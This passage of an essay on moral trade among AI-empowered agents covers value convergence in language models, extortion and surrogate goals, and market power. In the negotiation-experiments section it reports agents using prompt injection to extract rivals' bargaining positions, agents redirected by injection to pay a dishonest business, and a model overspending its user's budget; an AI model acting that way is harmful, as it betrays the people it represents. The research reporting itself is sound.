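Cowen is writing mainly about art, food and other products, and more variety in these doesn't have to mean more variety in values. Maystre and colleagues found that disagreement within countries fell slightly over the period they studied. Jackson and Medvedev found that it rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend. So trade may well increase the diversity of outcomes each person can enjoy, but neither study shows that it increases the diversity of values within a country.

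### Fitting in to keep the peace

People may also conform because being different puts them at a disadvantage. Forethought points out that people with very unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to cooperate or trade. A group whose morals differ sharply from its neighbours' may also face coercion. People often change only what they say and do at first, but their beliefs may eventually change too.

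Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church for much of the 19th century. In 1887 the US Congress tried to end it by passing a law that dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and let the government seize much of its property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that its members should stop entering plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

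This wasn't a moral trade, because the Church gave up polygamy to end a punishment and would have preferred to be left alone. The change helped Utah become a state in 1896 and brought Mormons closer to other Americans, but those benefits don't make it a free choice. Forethought gives other examples of values spreading under pressure, such as religious conversion by conquest and the end of slavery in countries that Britain pressed to abolish it.

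It is hard to tell from survey data whether people adopted a value under pressure or because they found it attractive. Two countries that become more alike as they trade may have learned from each other, or the weaker one may have given way to keep its access to a market. Tabellini and Magistretti checked for this and concluded that pressure from democratic partners couldn't explain their results.

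If AI made bargaining very easy, people with unusual values could find partners anywhere, so they would probably depend less on their neighbours' approval. But AI could also make it much easier to detect people who only pretended to conform. For a time, the Mormons continued to hold their beliefs in private, and some went on practising polygamy in secret, which would be harder under better surveillance.

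### Do AI models want the same things?

AI models can resemble each other without trading or even communicating. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. There were 500 outcomes in all. They repeated each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

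Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and σ is 1 for both, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' utilities. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. The stronger models also had similar views on 150 American policy proposals, while the views of simulated politicians varied much more.

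Some of this convergence may come from a fall in random error as models answer more consistently. Weak models' inconsistent answers would make their measured utilities differ even if their underlying preferences were the same. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random.

The questions may also create some apparent preferences, because they make a model choose between two options and don't allow an answer of indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can produce large changes in the values a model seems to hold. The models in *Utility Engineering* are also old by now, with none released after 2024.

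Mazeika and colleagues think models' values converge mainly because companies train them on much the same text. If so, different training should produce different values. They tested this by asking an AI to simulate a citizens' assembly made up of people from the US census, then training a small model to share the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political views moved away from those of the other models. So more capable models don't have to share the same values, at least at this size, and developers could make them more diverse.

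#### Two metaphors for time

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, looks at what models write instead of what they choose. The researchers collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. They also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, with 50 answers from each. Although the models hadn't seen each other's answers, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

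This is strong evidence that models write alike, but weaker evidence that they share the same values. Two models could both compare time to a river and still differ on whether to save a forest. A model may also be able to give many more answers than it usually does. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to list several answers with a probability for each, and got much more varied writing. They attribute part of the sameness to training, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar.

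People may become more alike if they rely on similar models. Asking an AI for help with a wedding speech makes the speech slightly less personal. If people also ask AIs what to do with their shares of a galaxy, they might all get the same suggestion, and might never think of what they would have chosen alone.

#### When models copy each other

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied interaction directly in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language models at random from a group. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, and both scored points if their choices matched. The models could remember only their own recent rounds and couldn't see the rest of the group's choices.

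The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when a model showed no initial preference between them, so the interaction had produced a bias. A large enough minority of models that always used a different name could also get the whole group to switch.

Researchers have used this game for decades, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might have recognised it and recalled its usual outcome from their training data instead of discovering one together. Ashery and colleagues replied that simple recall couldn't explain why different models produced different group behaviour. Recall also wouldn't determine which name a group chose.

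Both sides are discussing a convention, which is much easier to change than a value. A driver who moves from France to Britain starts driving on the left without changing her mind about anything important. The models' goal was to score points, and they had no preference for any particular name. If using a certain name had been a goal in itself for one of them, that model would have had a reason to resist changing it.

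#### Training or interaction?

To separate the effects of training and interaction, researchers would have to measure each model's preferences before any interaction, let some of the models interact, and then measure them all again. *Utility Engineering* and *Artificial Hivemind* took only the first measurement, so the similarities they found can't come from interaction during the experiment. Ashery and colleagues observed interaction changing what models did in a game, but nobody showed that it changed what the models would choose elsewhere.

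Most deployed models can't learn permanent values from a trading partner, because their parameters don't change while they are being used. A trade can affect a model's later behaviour only if the model keeps a record of the conversation or its developer trains on the results. Models also influence each other indirectly when companies train new ones on text that older ones wrote. This is a kind of copying, but a company can train on any model's text that it can get, whereas Axelrod's villages could copy each other only if they already had something in common.

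If AI systems end up with similar values, trade may have contributed little, because the systems might have started out alike. Systems that started out alike would also have less to gain from moral trade, since they would disagree about less.

### Thinking further apart

AI could drive people's values further apart by helping them reflect more on morality. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree today.

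If two people start at the same point and each take n one-metre steps in random directions, they typically end up about √(2n) metres apart. That is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. Forethought expects that superintelligence could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

But people's steps may not be independent. If two people take nine tenths of their steps together, because their AI advisers give them the same arguments, they will be only about 45 metres apart after 10,000 steps. Reflection also isn't random if some arguments are better than others. In that case, people are like walkers heading for the same mountain, who will meet however far apart they start.

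Forethought accepts that good advice would expose mistakes in reasoning and settle some moral disputes, such as those between people who disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which suggests that much better thinkers might settle questions that people have argued about for centuries.

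Whether people would reach the same moral views depends partly on whether moral facts exist. If they do, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs. But Forethought thinks the truth could strike most people as very strange, and they might refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no moral facts, people who start with different intuitions and weigh arguments differently would have little reason to agree.

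They would also have to agree on many questions, including what makes a life go well, whether anything else matters, how to trade one good against another and how quickly each good loses value as there is more of it. If there are 20 such questions and two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

People may not want open-ended reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and Forethought expects many people would use AI the same way. An environmentalist might ask for the best way to protect nature and never ask whether nature is what matters most. Her values would become more precise, but her basic commitment would stay the same. People might also change their minds and bodies in very different ways, which would give them even less in common.

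*Artificial Hivemind* gives reason to doubt that advice would produce so much variety. If a few similar models advised everyone, they could steer people towards the same conclusions, right or wrong. For reflection to increase diversity, people would need advisers that differed from each other, or that took each person's starting point seriously.

#### What might carry over to advanced AI

Copying and coordination are the two mechanisms most likely to carry over to AI agents. Axelrod's result doesn't depend on human psychology, so it should apply to any agents that copy those they have something in common with. AI systems that work together will also need shared conventions, and experiments by Ashery and colleagues suggest that they can form these without a central authority.

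The past effect of trade on values is a less reliable guide to its effect among AI-empowered agents. In Maystre and colleagues' explanation, children adopt new tastes because companies make more products for large markets than for small ones. If AI could make films and clothes very cheaply, a community of a few thousand people might have more of its own films than anyone could watch, and foreign ones would be less tempting. An AI system has no childhood in which to pick up new tastes, and its developer can decide what it learns. If AI delegates did all the trading, their principals might never encounter the foreign goods and people that seem to have changed values in the past.

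The survey evidence also comes from a world in which people need jobs, neighbours and customers. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. Those reasons could disappear once human labour has little economic value. If Talhelm is right that wealth lets people express differences they already have, a much richer world could become more diverse. But it could become more uniform if everyone spent that wealth on advice from the same few models.

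## Could threats and unequal power turn bargaining against diversity?

An AI adviser that can work out what a rival wants can also work out what the rival would hate, so it can help its owner make threats as well as offers. A successful threat takes resources from someone and gives them nothing they wanted in return. Even if nobody makes threats, unequal power can reduce the number of values that shape the future, because weak parties get small shares or have no say.

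### Offers and threats

Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a lot. Suppose each has 50 units of resources. Alice spends hers on statues and Bob spends his on animal sanctuaries, and each unit is worth one point to its owner. If they ignore each other, each gets 50 points.

Perhaps Alice already keeps pigs for meat. If better sheds would cost her 2 units and be worth 6 to Bob, he can pay her 4 to build them. Both are then 2 units better off than if they had never met, so this is an ordinary moral trade.

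Now imagine that Alice has no pigs. She commits to spending 1 unit on a farm whose only purpose is to make pigs suffer, unless Bob gives her 10 units. Bob thinks such a farm would be as bad as losing 20 units.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore each other | 50 | 50 |
| Bob pays | 60 | 40 |
| Bob refuses and Alice builds the farm | 49 | 30 |

Bob would have been better off if Alice had never been there. The payment can still look like a deal that benefits them both, because he does better by paying than by refusing.

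Standard bargaining rules don't screen out threats like this. If the disagreement point is that Alice builds the farm, Nash's rule gives her 59.5 and Bob 40.5. She gets the larger share only because she can hurt him with little loss to herself.

The threat works only if Bob believes it. Once he has refused, building the farm would leave Alice a unit worse off, so he might expect her not to build it. She could remove his doubts by giving the job to an AI that she can't call off. The "iron-clad contracts" that Forethought expects from superintelligence would help Bob trust Alice's promises, but similar technology could make her threats just as believable.

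Bob could protect himself by committing first to never paying. If Alice found out in time, she would have no reason to threaten him. But if each committed before learning what the other had done, she would build the farm and both would lose.

If Bob pays, other people may copy Alice. Five of them could take all 50 of his units, because each time he would rather lose 10 than suffer harm worth 20. Nobody would have hurt a pig, but Bob would have nothing left for sanctuaries.

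Alice is harder to threaten, because she cares only about her statues. Forethought also suggests that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. So even if nobody carried out a threat, extortion could gradually move resources from people who care about the suffering of others to people who don't.

### The cost of carrying out threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought argue that even a small risk of someone carrying out threats could cancel much of the benefit of trade. Suppose trade raises Bob's score for the whole future from 50 out of 100 to 90, and he thinks a unit of resources spent on making animals suffer does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent on sanctuaries does good. If people used 2% of all resources to carry out threats against him, his score would fall back to 50, and if they used 4.5%, it would fall to zero. A 10% chance that they used 20%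 of all resources this way would lower his expected score by as much as a certainty that they used 2%.

If Bob gave good and bad equal weight, using 2% of resources this way would lose him only 2 points. But Forethought notes that many moral views give more weight to bad things. Some hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Great suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than great happiness.

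Other views limit how much value good things can add. Suppose good things can add at most 100 points and bad things can subtract at most 100, and a vast civilisation contains 1,000 points' worth of good things and 200 points' worth of bad ones. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limits, we get 800, which is capped at 100. If we apply the limits first, the good counts as 100 and the bad as −100, so the total is zero. If there is no limit on the bad, this second method gives −100, which is worse than an empty universe.

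If people whose values have an upper limit count good and bad separately, no amount of extra good can make up for a threat that someone carries out, even though such values seemed the easiest to accommodate by trade.

Forethought would give up a lot to prevent such threats, though it admits it hasn't studied them closely. Researchers have published little about them, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

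Most countries have laws against blackmail and extortion, but Forethought isn't sure that groups with different values would all accept a similar law for the whole future, or that it would last. People who expected to profit from threats would have reason to oppose it. To tell threats from offers, courts would also have to find out whether Alice built her farm for the meat or to get Bob's money.

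### Giving threats a harmless target

Tobias Baumann proposed a way to make threats less destructive in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a 2018 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Bob would let an AI delegate bargain for him. The delegate would care about animals as he does, but would also have a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to attract threats. For example, it might dislike platinum spheres of one exact diameter as much as it dislikes cruel farms.

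Alice could then threaten to make a sphere rather than threaten to build a farm. If the sphere is slightly cheaper and the delegate gives in just as readily, she has a reason to switch. If negotiations fail and she carries out her threat, she produces a useless ball of metal and Bob keeps his 50 points, whereas the farm would have left him with 30.

The surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, because the delegate still gives Alice 10 units when it yields. The goal also works only if Alice believes that the delegate really objects to spheres. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten the animals instead. An AI whose goals she could inspect might convince her more easily than a person could.

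Bob also has to choose the goal carefully. If spheres are too easy to make, he may attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. If the delegate hates them too much, it may waste his resources hunting for them. And a surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from an enemy who wants to hurt him and doesn't care about being paid.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, develops a related idea. People let delegates play a game for them, trusting the delegates to play well but unable to predict what they will do. The people can agree in advance to change the delegates' instructions. The change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the delegates play.

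Suppose two countries send AI delegates to settle who owns an island worth 10 points. Each delegate can press its country's claim or yield. If only one presses, its country gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, the countries share the island and get 5 each. If both press, the countries go to war and each loses 10.

The countries could agree that if both delegates press, nobody will fight or use the island, so each country gets 0. They would still build the delegates to treat this outcome as worth −10. The delegates face the same choices and scores as before, so they should behave the same way. Each country gains 2 points on average if the chance of war would have been 20%, and neither loses anything if there would have been no chance of war.

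The improvement depends on the delegates playing both versions of the game the same way. A delegate that started to care about the real consequences would press more often once it realised there would be no war. Such improvements can also be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under certain assumptions about how delegates play, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as games get larger.

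The countries may also disagree about what should replace the war. One might prefer to leave the island empty, while the other wants to toss a coin for it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this problem for players who submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate a bad outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player who chooses the program they expect to do best gets at least the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome. For each country, that is 0 instead of −10. But renegotiation can't guarantee them more than this minimum, so a country might avoid the war and still get no part of the island.

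### Losing out without threats

Bargaining serves only the values of the people who take part and of anyone they care about. Forethought therefore considers concentrated power one of the main obstacles to reaching a very good future through trade. If one person in 100 holds a certain moral view and ten people picked at random make all the decisions, there is a 90% chance that none of them holds it. With 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

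Forethought considers what trade could do for views held by as few as one person in a million. If a million decision-makers were chosen at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of them held such a view. Powerful people aren't a random sample, and if they rose to power in similar ways, they probably have similar values, which makes it more likely that none of them holds a rare one.

Wider participation doesn't always protect minorities, because a majority can ban things it barely cares about. For example, 90 people in a town might find the bells of a small temple mildly annoying and each be willing to pay $1 to silence them, while ten worshippers would each pay $50 to keep them ringing. A ban would pass by 90 votes to ten, although it is worth only $90 to its supporters and costs the worshippers $500. If the worshippers instead paid each neighbour $2 to put up with the bells, at a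 cost of $18 per worshipper, everyone would be better off than under the ban. Forethought adds that people may vote to show loyalty to their group, in which case the majority may not even want what it votes for.

AI delegates could make payments like these easy to arrange, as Krier hopes. But people who can ban something can also threaten to ban it. Neighbours who had never noticed the bells could propose a ban just to collect nearly $50 from each worshipper. The worshippers would be safer with a right that no ordinary vote could remove.

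A weak party may have a say in the final deal and still get very little. For example, a war between two unequal powers might leave the stronger with 97 units out of 100, leave the weaker with 1 and destroy 2. If they avoid the war and split the 2 units they save equally, the weaker side ends up with 2 units. This may be plenty if its values are saturating and it gets the kind of resources it needs. If its values are linear, it gets only 2% of what it wants. It remains independent and keeps its own values, but the stronger side decides how to use the other 98 units.

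### Do better agents get better deals?

People's bargaining power may come to depend partly on which AI they use. In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, language models negotiated for buyers and sellers, and the results suggest that people with better models often get better deals.

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale price, the buyer had a budget, and they could negotiate for up to 30 rounds. To measure the cost of using a weaker model, they compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing of models had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price on average. When it bought from the much weaker GPT-3.5, it got 17.4% off. On average, sellers with one of three weaker models took in about 9.5% less than sellers with DeepSeek-R1, and buyers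 with the weaker models paid 1% to 2% more.

Some models also did not follow their instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Buyers with larger budgets tended to haggle less. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its trial with employees' real belongings. Its stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 got $38 from the same buyer. People whose agents used the stronger model also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the company controlled for the seller's asking price. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of two test markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker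 model's.

Instructions mattered more in a competition run by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared only the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

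Agents told to be warm reached more deals. This helped them earn more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, although they got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less total value for the two sides to share.

The agent that claimed the most for itself used *prompt injection*, putting commands in its messages to trick other agents into revealing their bargaining positions. Those agents rated it among the worst to deal with. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop other agents from discovering the plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for its own gains, the total value it created and the other side's satisfaction. Prompt injection would be especially dangerous in moral bargaining, because if Bob's agent revealed the most he would pay to prevent animal suffering,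 Alice would know how much to demand.

A party's bargaining power also depends on how many alternatives it has, so it helps to study whole markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes simulated markets in which up to 100 AI agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. Each customer wanted a restaurant or contractor that met all their requirements, at the lowest possible price. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

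When the agents had to search for themselves, a longer list of options led to worse choices. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, and all of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received. The bias was weakest in a test with GPT-4.1, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%. If agents bargained over values in the same way, groups that could send proposals quickly would have an advantage, and a small group with a better compromise might offer it too late.

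Bansal and colleagues also let businesses use fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but prompt injection often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. So a better agent can protect its user from manipulation as well as haggle more effectively.

Small losses could add up over many deals. Someone who lost 2% of her remaining wealth in each of 50 deals would end up with about 36% of what she started with. She might not notice, just as the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trial did not.

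These experiments concerned prices and other ordinary terms, not moral values. A buyer can compare a price with what other sellers charge, but there is no standard for what someone should receive in return for giving up a galaxy or tolerating a practice they find cruel. But there may be more to gain from a moral trade. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, every dollar the buyer saved was a dollar the seller lost. Victoria and Paul each gave up little and gained a lot, so either could have had the weaker agent and still been happy with the deal. None of the experiments measured how the agents would respond to a threat like Alice's.

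### Markets and elections

Liberal institutions may be able to spread power out after it becomes concentrated. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) argues that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even the distant future. It points out that the first owners of a resource don't necessarily keep it, because markets move it to whoever values it most. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates the global market today. An owner who refuses to sell gives other people a reason to invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

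Goldstein and Salib apply this argument to space, where the first country or company to reach a star system might claim it. They would divide space into medium-sized pieces of private property and let the owners trade, even if the first to arrive became the first owners. They think common ownership would weaken people's incentive to use resources well, and very small pieces would be hard to combine for a large project. Like Shahidi and colleagues, they expect AI to lower transaction costs, which would help such markets work.

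Markets may also give weaker parties something to offer. Two civilisations with linear values can't both gain by swapping identical galaxies, but Goldstein and Salib suggest that one could specialise in propulsion and the other in building computers. Every year of delay puts more galaxies permanently out of reach, so both would gain if their combined work let them set out sooner. This could work even if one civilisation were better at everything, because it would still gain by concentrating on the work where its advantage was greatest and buying the rest.

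But what people will pay depends on how much they own as well as how much they care. If 1,000 villagers with $1,000 each gave everything they have to save a sacred valley, they could offer $1 million. A billionaire who wants to build a golf course there could outbid them with $2 million, 0.2% of his fortune. Goldstein and Salib recognise that markets measure value in money, and they would use taxes to move wealth from rich to poor. For that to protect the valley, the villagers would need enough political power to get the taxes passed.

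Goldstein and Salib also discuss why the rich might agree to share power, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor are strong enough to revolt, the rich would rather give them money than fight. But the poor don't trust a promise of future payments, because the rich could stop paying once the threat of revolt had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more credible, because the vote is hard to take back.

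In this model, democracy depends on the threat of revolt, so if AI made revolt hopeless, the rich would have less reason to extend or respect the vote. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with rulers. These developments could preserve some balance of power, but if more people had powerful weapons, more people could make terrible threats.

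### Who controls enforcement?

The US government could break up Standard Oil because it had the power to enforce its decision. AI could make court orders much harder to evade if the courts controlled it, but an order against a company would be useless if that company controlled the AI that was supposed to enforce it.

Goldstein and Salib describe four ways in which people or AIs might own advanced AI:

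- The government owns one dominant system.
- A few companies own similar systems and compete fiercely.
- Cheap systems are nearly as good as the best, so ownership is widespread.
- Billions of AIs own themselves and sell their labour.

The argument looks strongest when ownership is widespread. No owner can then easily overpower the rest, and the government depends on many people for its taxes. It would lose revenue if they refused to pay or shut down production, much as it does when workers strike.

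Goldstein and Salib think democracy could also cope with a single company that owned all AI labour, because voters would readily support taxing the company heavily or seizing it. But winning the vote would not be enough if the army and the police relied on the company's AI. If the government owned the only dominant AI system, the people in charge of it might be able to ignore an election they had lost.

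Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for advanced AI to produce an all-powerful institution in a liberal democracy. They ask why groups with different values would agree to such an institution when contracts, elections and laws already let them make commitments of different lengths and strengths. This is a good reason to doubt that secure groups would voluntarily give up their independence. But a group that expected to lose a war or a long series of votes might prefer a permanent deal, and a group strong enough to seize power wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

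Reliable enforcement could protect minorities as well as threaten them. If a constitution guaranteed the temple's right to ring its bells, an AI that enforced it could stop the neighbours from imposing a ban. The same AI could enforce a ban so thoroughly that nobody rang a bell even in secret, so the worshippers' safety would depend on who could change the AI's instructions.

They would also need to protect the voting system. If every AI had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and win any election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs designed to do what particular people want, limiting the total share of AI votes, or restricting how fast AIs can reproduce. They also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs, which would add some diversity of values by law. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules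 in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Countries would need to adopt such rules before giving AIs the vote, because afterwards the AIs and their creators might have enough votes to block the rules.

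## Why would it matter if diverse values disappeared?

Goldstein and Salib suggest a law that would make new AIs differ in their politics. Such a law would be pointless if nobody lost anything when those differences disappeared. There are several reasons to think people would lose something, but they don't all support the same kind of diversity. Some support having many independent people with different values, while others support only having a varied world, which a single ruler could create.

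### Insurance against a wrong view

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the best future fills every galaxy with bliss, and a 40% chance that only ordinary life near Earth matters. Ordinary life needs 1% of all resources. If bliss gets everything, the future has a 60% chance of being ideal and a 40% chance of being worthless. If ordinary life gets its 1% and bliss gets the rest, the future will be at least 99% as good as possible whichever view is right. On average it achieves 99.4% of the possible value instead of 60%.

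This sum treats an ideal future as equally valuable on both views. MacAskill warns that there are many ways to compare the stakes of different moral theories, and that the choice between them can reverse the answer. Some people would reject this approach and follow whichever view they think is most likely to be right. *Stratified Utopia* points out that this rule would devote everything to bliss even if we were only 51% confident in that view.

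Insurance lowers the average result much more if both views are linear and imply different uses for the same galaxies. Giving everything to the more likely view achieves 60% on average, while an even split achieves 50% for certain. Someone who cares only about the average should refuse the split, unless the two sides could then improve on it by trading.

A cautious ruler could get this kind of insurance on her own, by dividing resources among the views she thought plausible. But she wouldn't do so if she felt certain, and she couldn't insure against being wrong in a way that had never occurred to her. Sharing power among many people gives some protection against both problems.

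Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how many people that might take. Most people in the model are "easygoers", who want only nearby galaxies, so the distant ones stay cheap. A few "bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to act on them everywhere. A few "rivals" want the same distant galaxies for something else. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally wealthy, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

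The table shows the average result if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds one "destroyer" per 100,000 people, and a single destroyer would ruin everything.

| People who share power | Value achieved | Value achieved with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

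Using a range of guesses for these rates, and allowing for other benefits of diversity, Forethought estimates that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million. It suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, and it thinks a lone destroyer is rather unlikely to succeed. The model assumes that the people in power differ as much as people picked at random. A hundred conspirators would probably be more alike, so they might provide little more insurance than one person.

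### Finding mistakes

Besides limiting the harm from mistakes, as insurance does, diverse values can help people discover them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, they should be free to try different ways of living, which he called experiments in living, and learn from the results. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society benefits when a few people develop unusual moral visions because, although most of these visions will be mistaken, some may be advances, like those of the first abolitionists.

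This argument depends on values having independent holders. If the custodian of Tomasik's planet founded a hundred very different societies, it could compare them only by its own merged utility function. If that function left out something important, the custodian would misjudge all hundred societies in the same way. The people in one of them might notice what was missing, but they would have no resources of their own to act on it.

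Independent people can correct errors without first agreeing on what is best. Goldstein and Salib make this point about elections, in which voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing the ideal policy.

Forethought adds that a dictator may be surrounded by people and AIs who tell her what she wants to hear. Rivals who don't depend on her can argue back, and Forethought thinks ten to a hundred of them would provide most of the benefit, as long as they talk to each other. Someone with a rare moral view could also use AI to develop the strongest case for it and show others what they had overlooked.

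One open-minded ruler might do much of this alone by telling her AIs to make the best case for every known moral view and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would reflect this thoroughly. At the lower rate, a group of 10,000 would have only a 63% chance of including such a person. The ruler would also be the only judge of which arguments were good.

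### Goods that don't fit together

Diversity of values could matter even if nobody's values were mistaken. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some genuine goods conflict, so no life or society can have all of them in full. A hermit's solitude and a parent's closeness to her children may both be worth having, but nobody can have both at once. Joseph Raz, another value pluralist, argued that people can shape their own lives only if they have a range of worthwhile options. If every society made the same compromise between solitude and family life, nobody could choose much of either.

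Berlin's argument mainly supports diversity of outcomes, which a single ruler could in principle provide by building both hermitages and family homes. But some ways of life depend on sincere belief. If everyone in a monastery thought prayer was useless, the buildings and timetable would survive but the religious life wouldn't. Religious life needs believers, but they don't have to own the monastery. Raz's argument also requires that they be able to leave, since otherwise they haven't been able to choose life there.

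*Stratified Utopia* proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn" principle, under which nobody who imagines the best future should find anything in it to mourn. This standard is too demanding when two groups want the same hill for different temples, or when someone would mourn the end of a cruel custom. It works better as a reason to check whether a small reserve could save something people love.

### Copies of the best life

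According to some theories of the good, variety is valuable in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same size. In one, people lead excellent but very different lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Total wellbeing is higher in the world of copies, so that world is better according to most standard theories.

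The draft proposes that extra lives add less value when many similar ones already exist. Here is a simplified version of its formula, for nine types of life:

V = x₁/(x₁ + 1) + x₂/(x₂ + 1) + … + x₉/(x₉ + 1)

Each x is the total wellbeing of all lives of one type. If 90 units of wellbeing go to one type, V is 90/91, or about 0.99. If nine types get 10 units each, V is 9 × 10/11, or about 8.2. Concentrating on the most efficient type might triple total wellbeing to 270, but V would still be less than 1. In the draft's own nine-type example, each life adds value to neighbouring types as well, so a world with one type can approach a score of 6, while a fully varied world can approach 9.

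In the full theory, a second copy is worth almost as much as the original, and the loss becomes large only when there are very many copies. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. In his responses to the comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill replies that anyone who values nature or art for its own sake already accepts that a world can be better without being better for anyone in it. He also asks whether you would want to spend a very long life repeating your single best moment, even if you never got bored.

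He accepts that some readers prefer the copies. *The Reified Referent* raises a different worry, that valuing variety could widen the range of experience in both directions, which would be dangerous if preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

The formula supports only diversity of outcomes. A dictator who accepted it would create all nine types, while a thousand independent owners might all create the happiest type, so that no other type existed.

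### What diversity can cost

If the right view is linear, most resources that go to other views are wasted. MacAskill counts about 20 billion galaxies that people could affect, so on such a view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Civilisation would also need to put the other galaxies to almost exactly the best use, because he expects the best uses to be far better than nearly all others. If a thousand groups divided everything equally, only one had the right view, and they found no useful trades, the future would achieve 0.1% of its potential.

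But handing everything to one of those groups at random would also achieve 0.1% on average, because the chance of picking the right group is one in a thousand. So this is a good argument for persuading people, but not for concentrating power, unless whoever takes power is likely to have better values than average.

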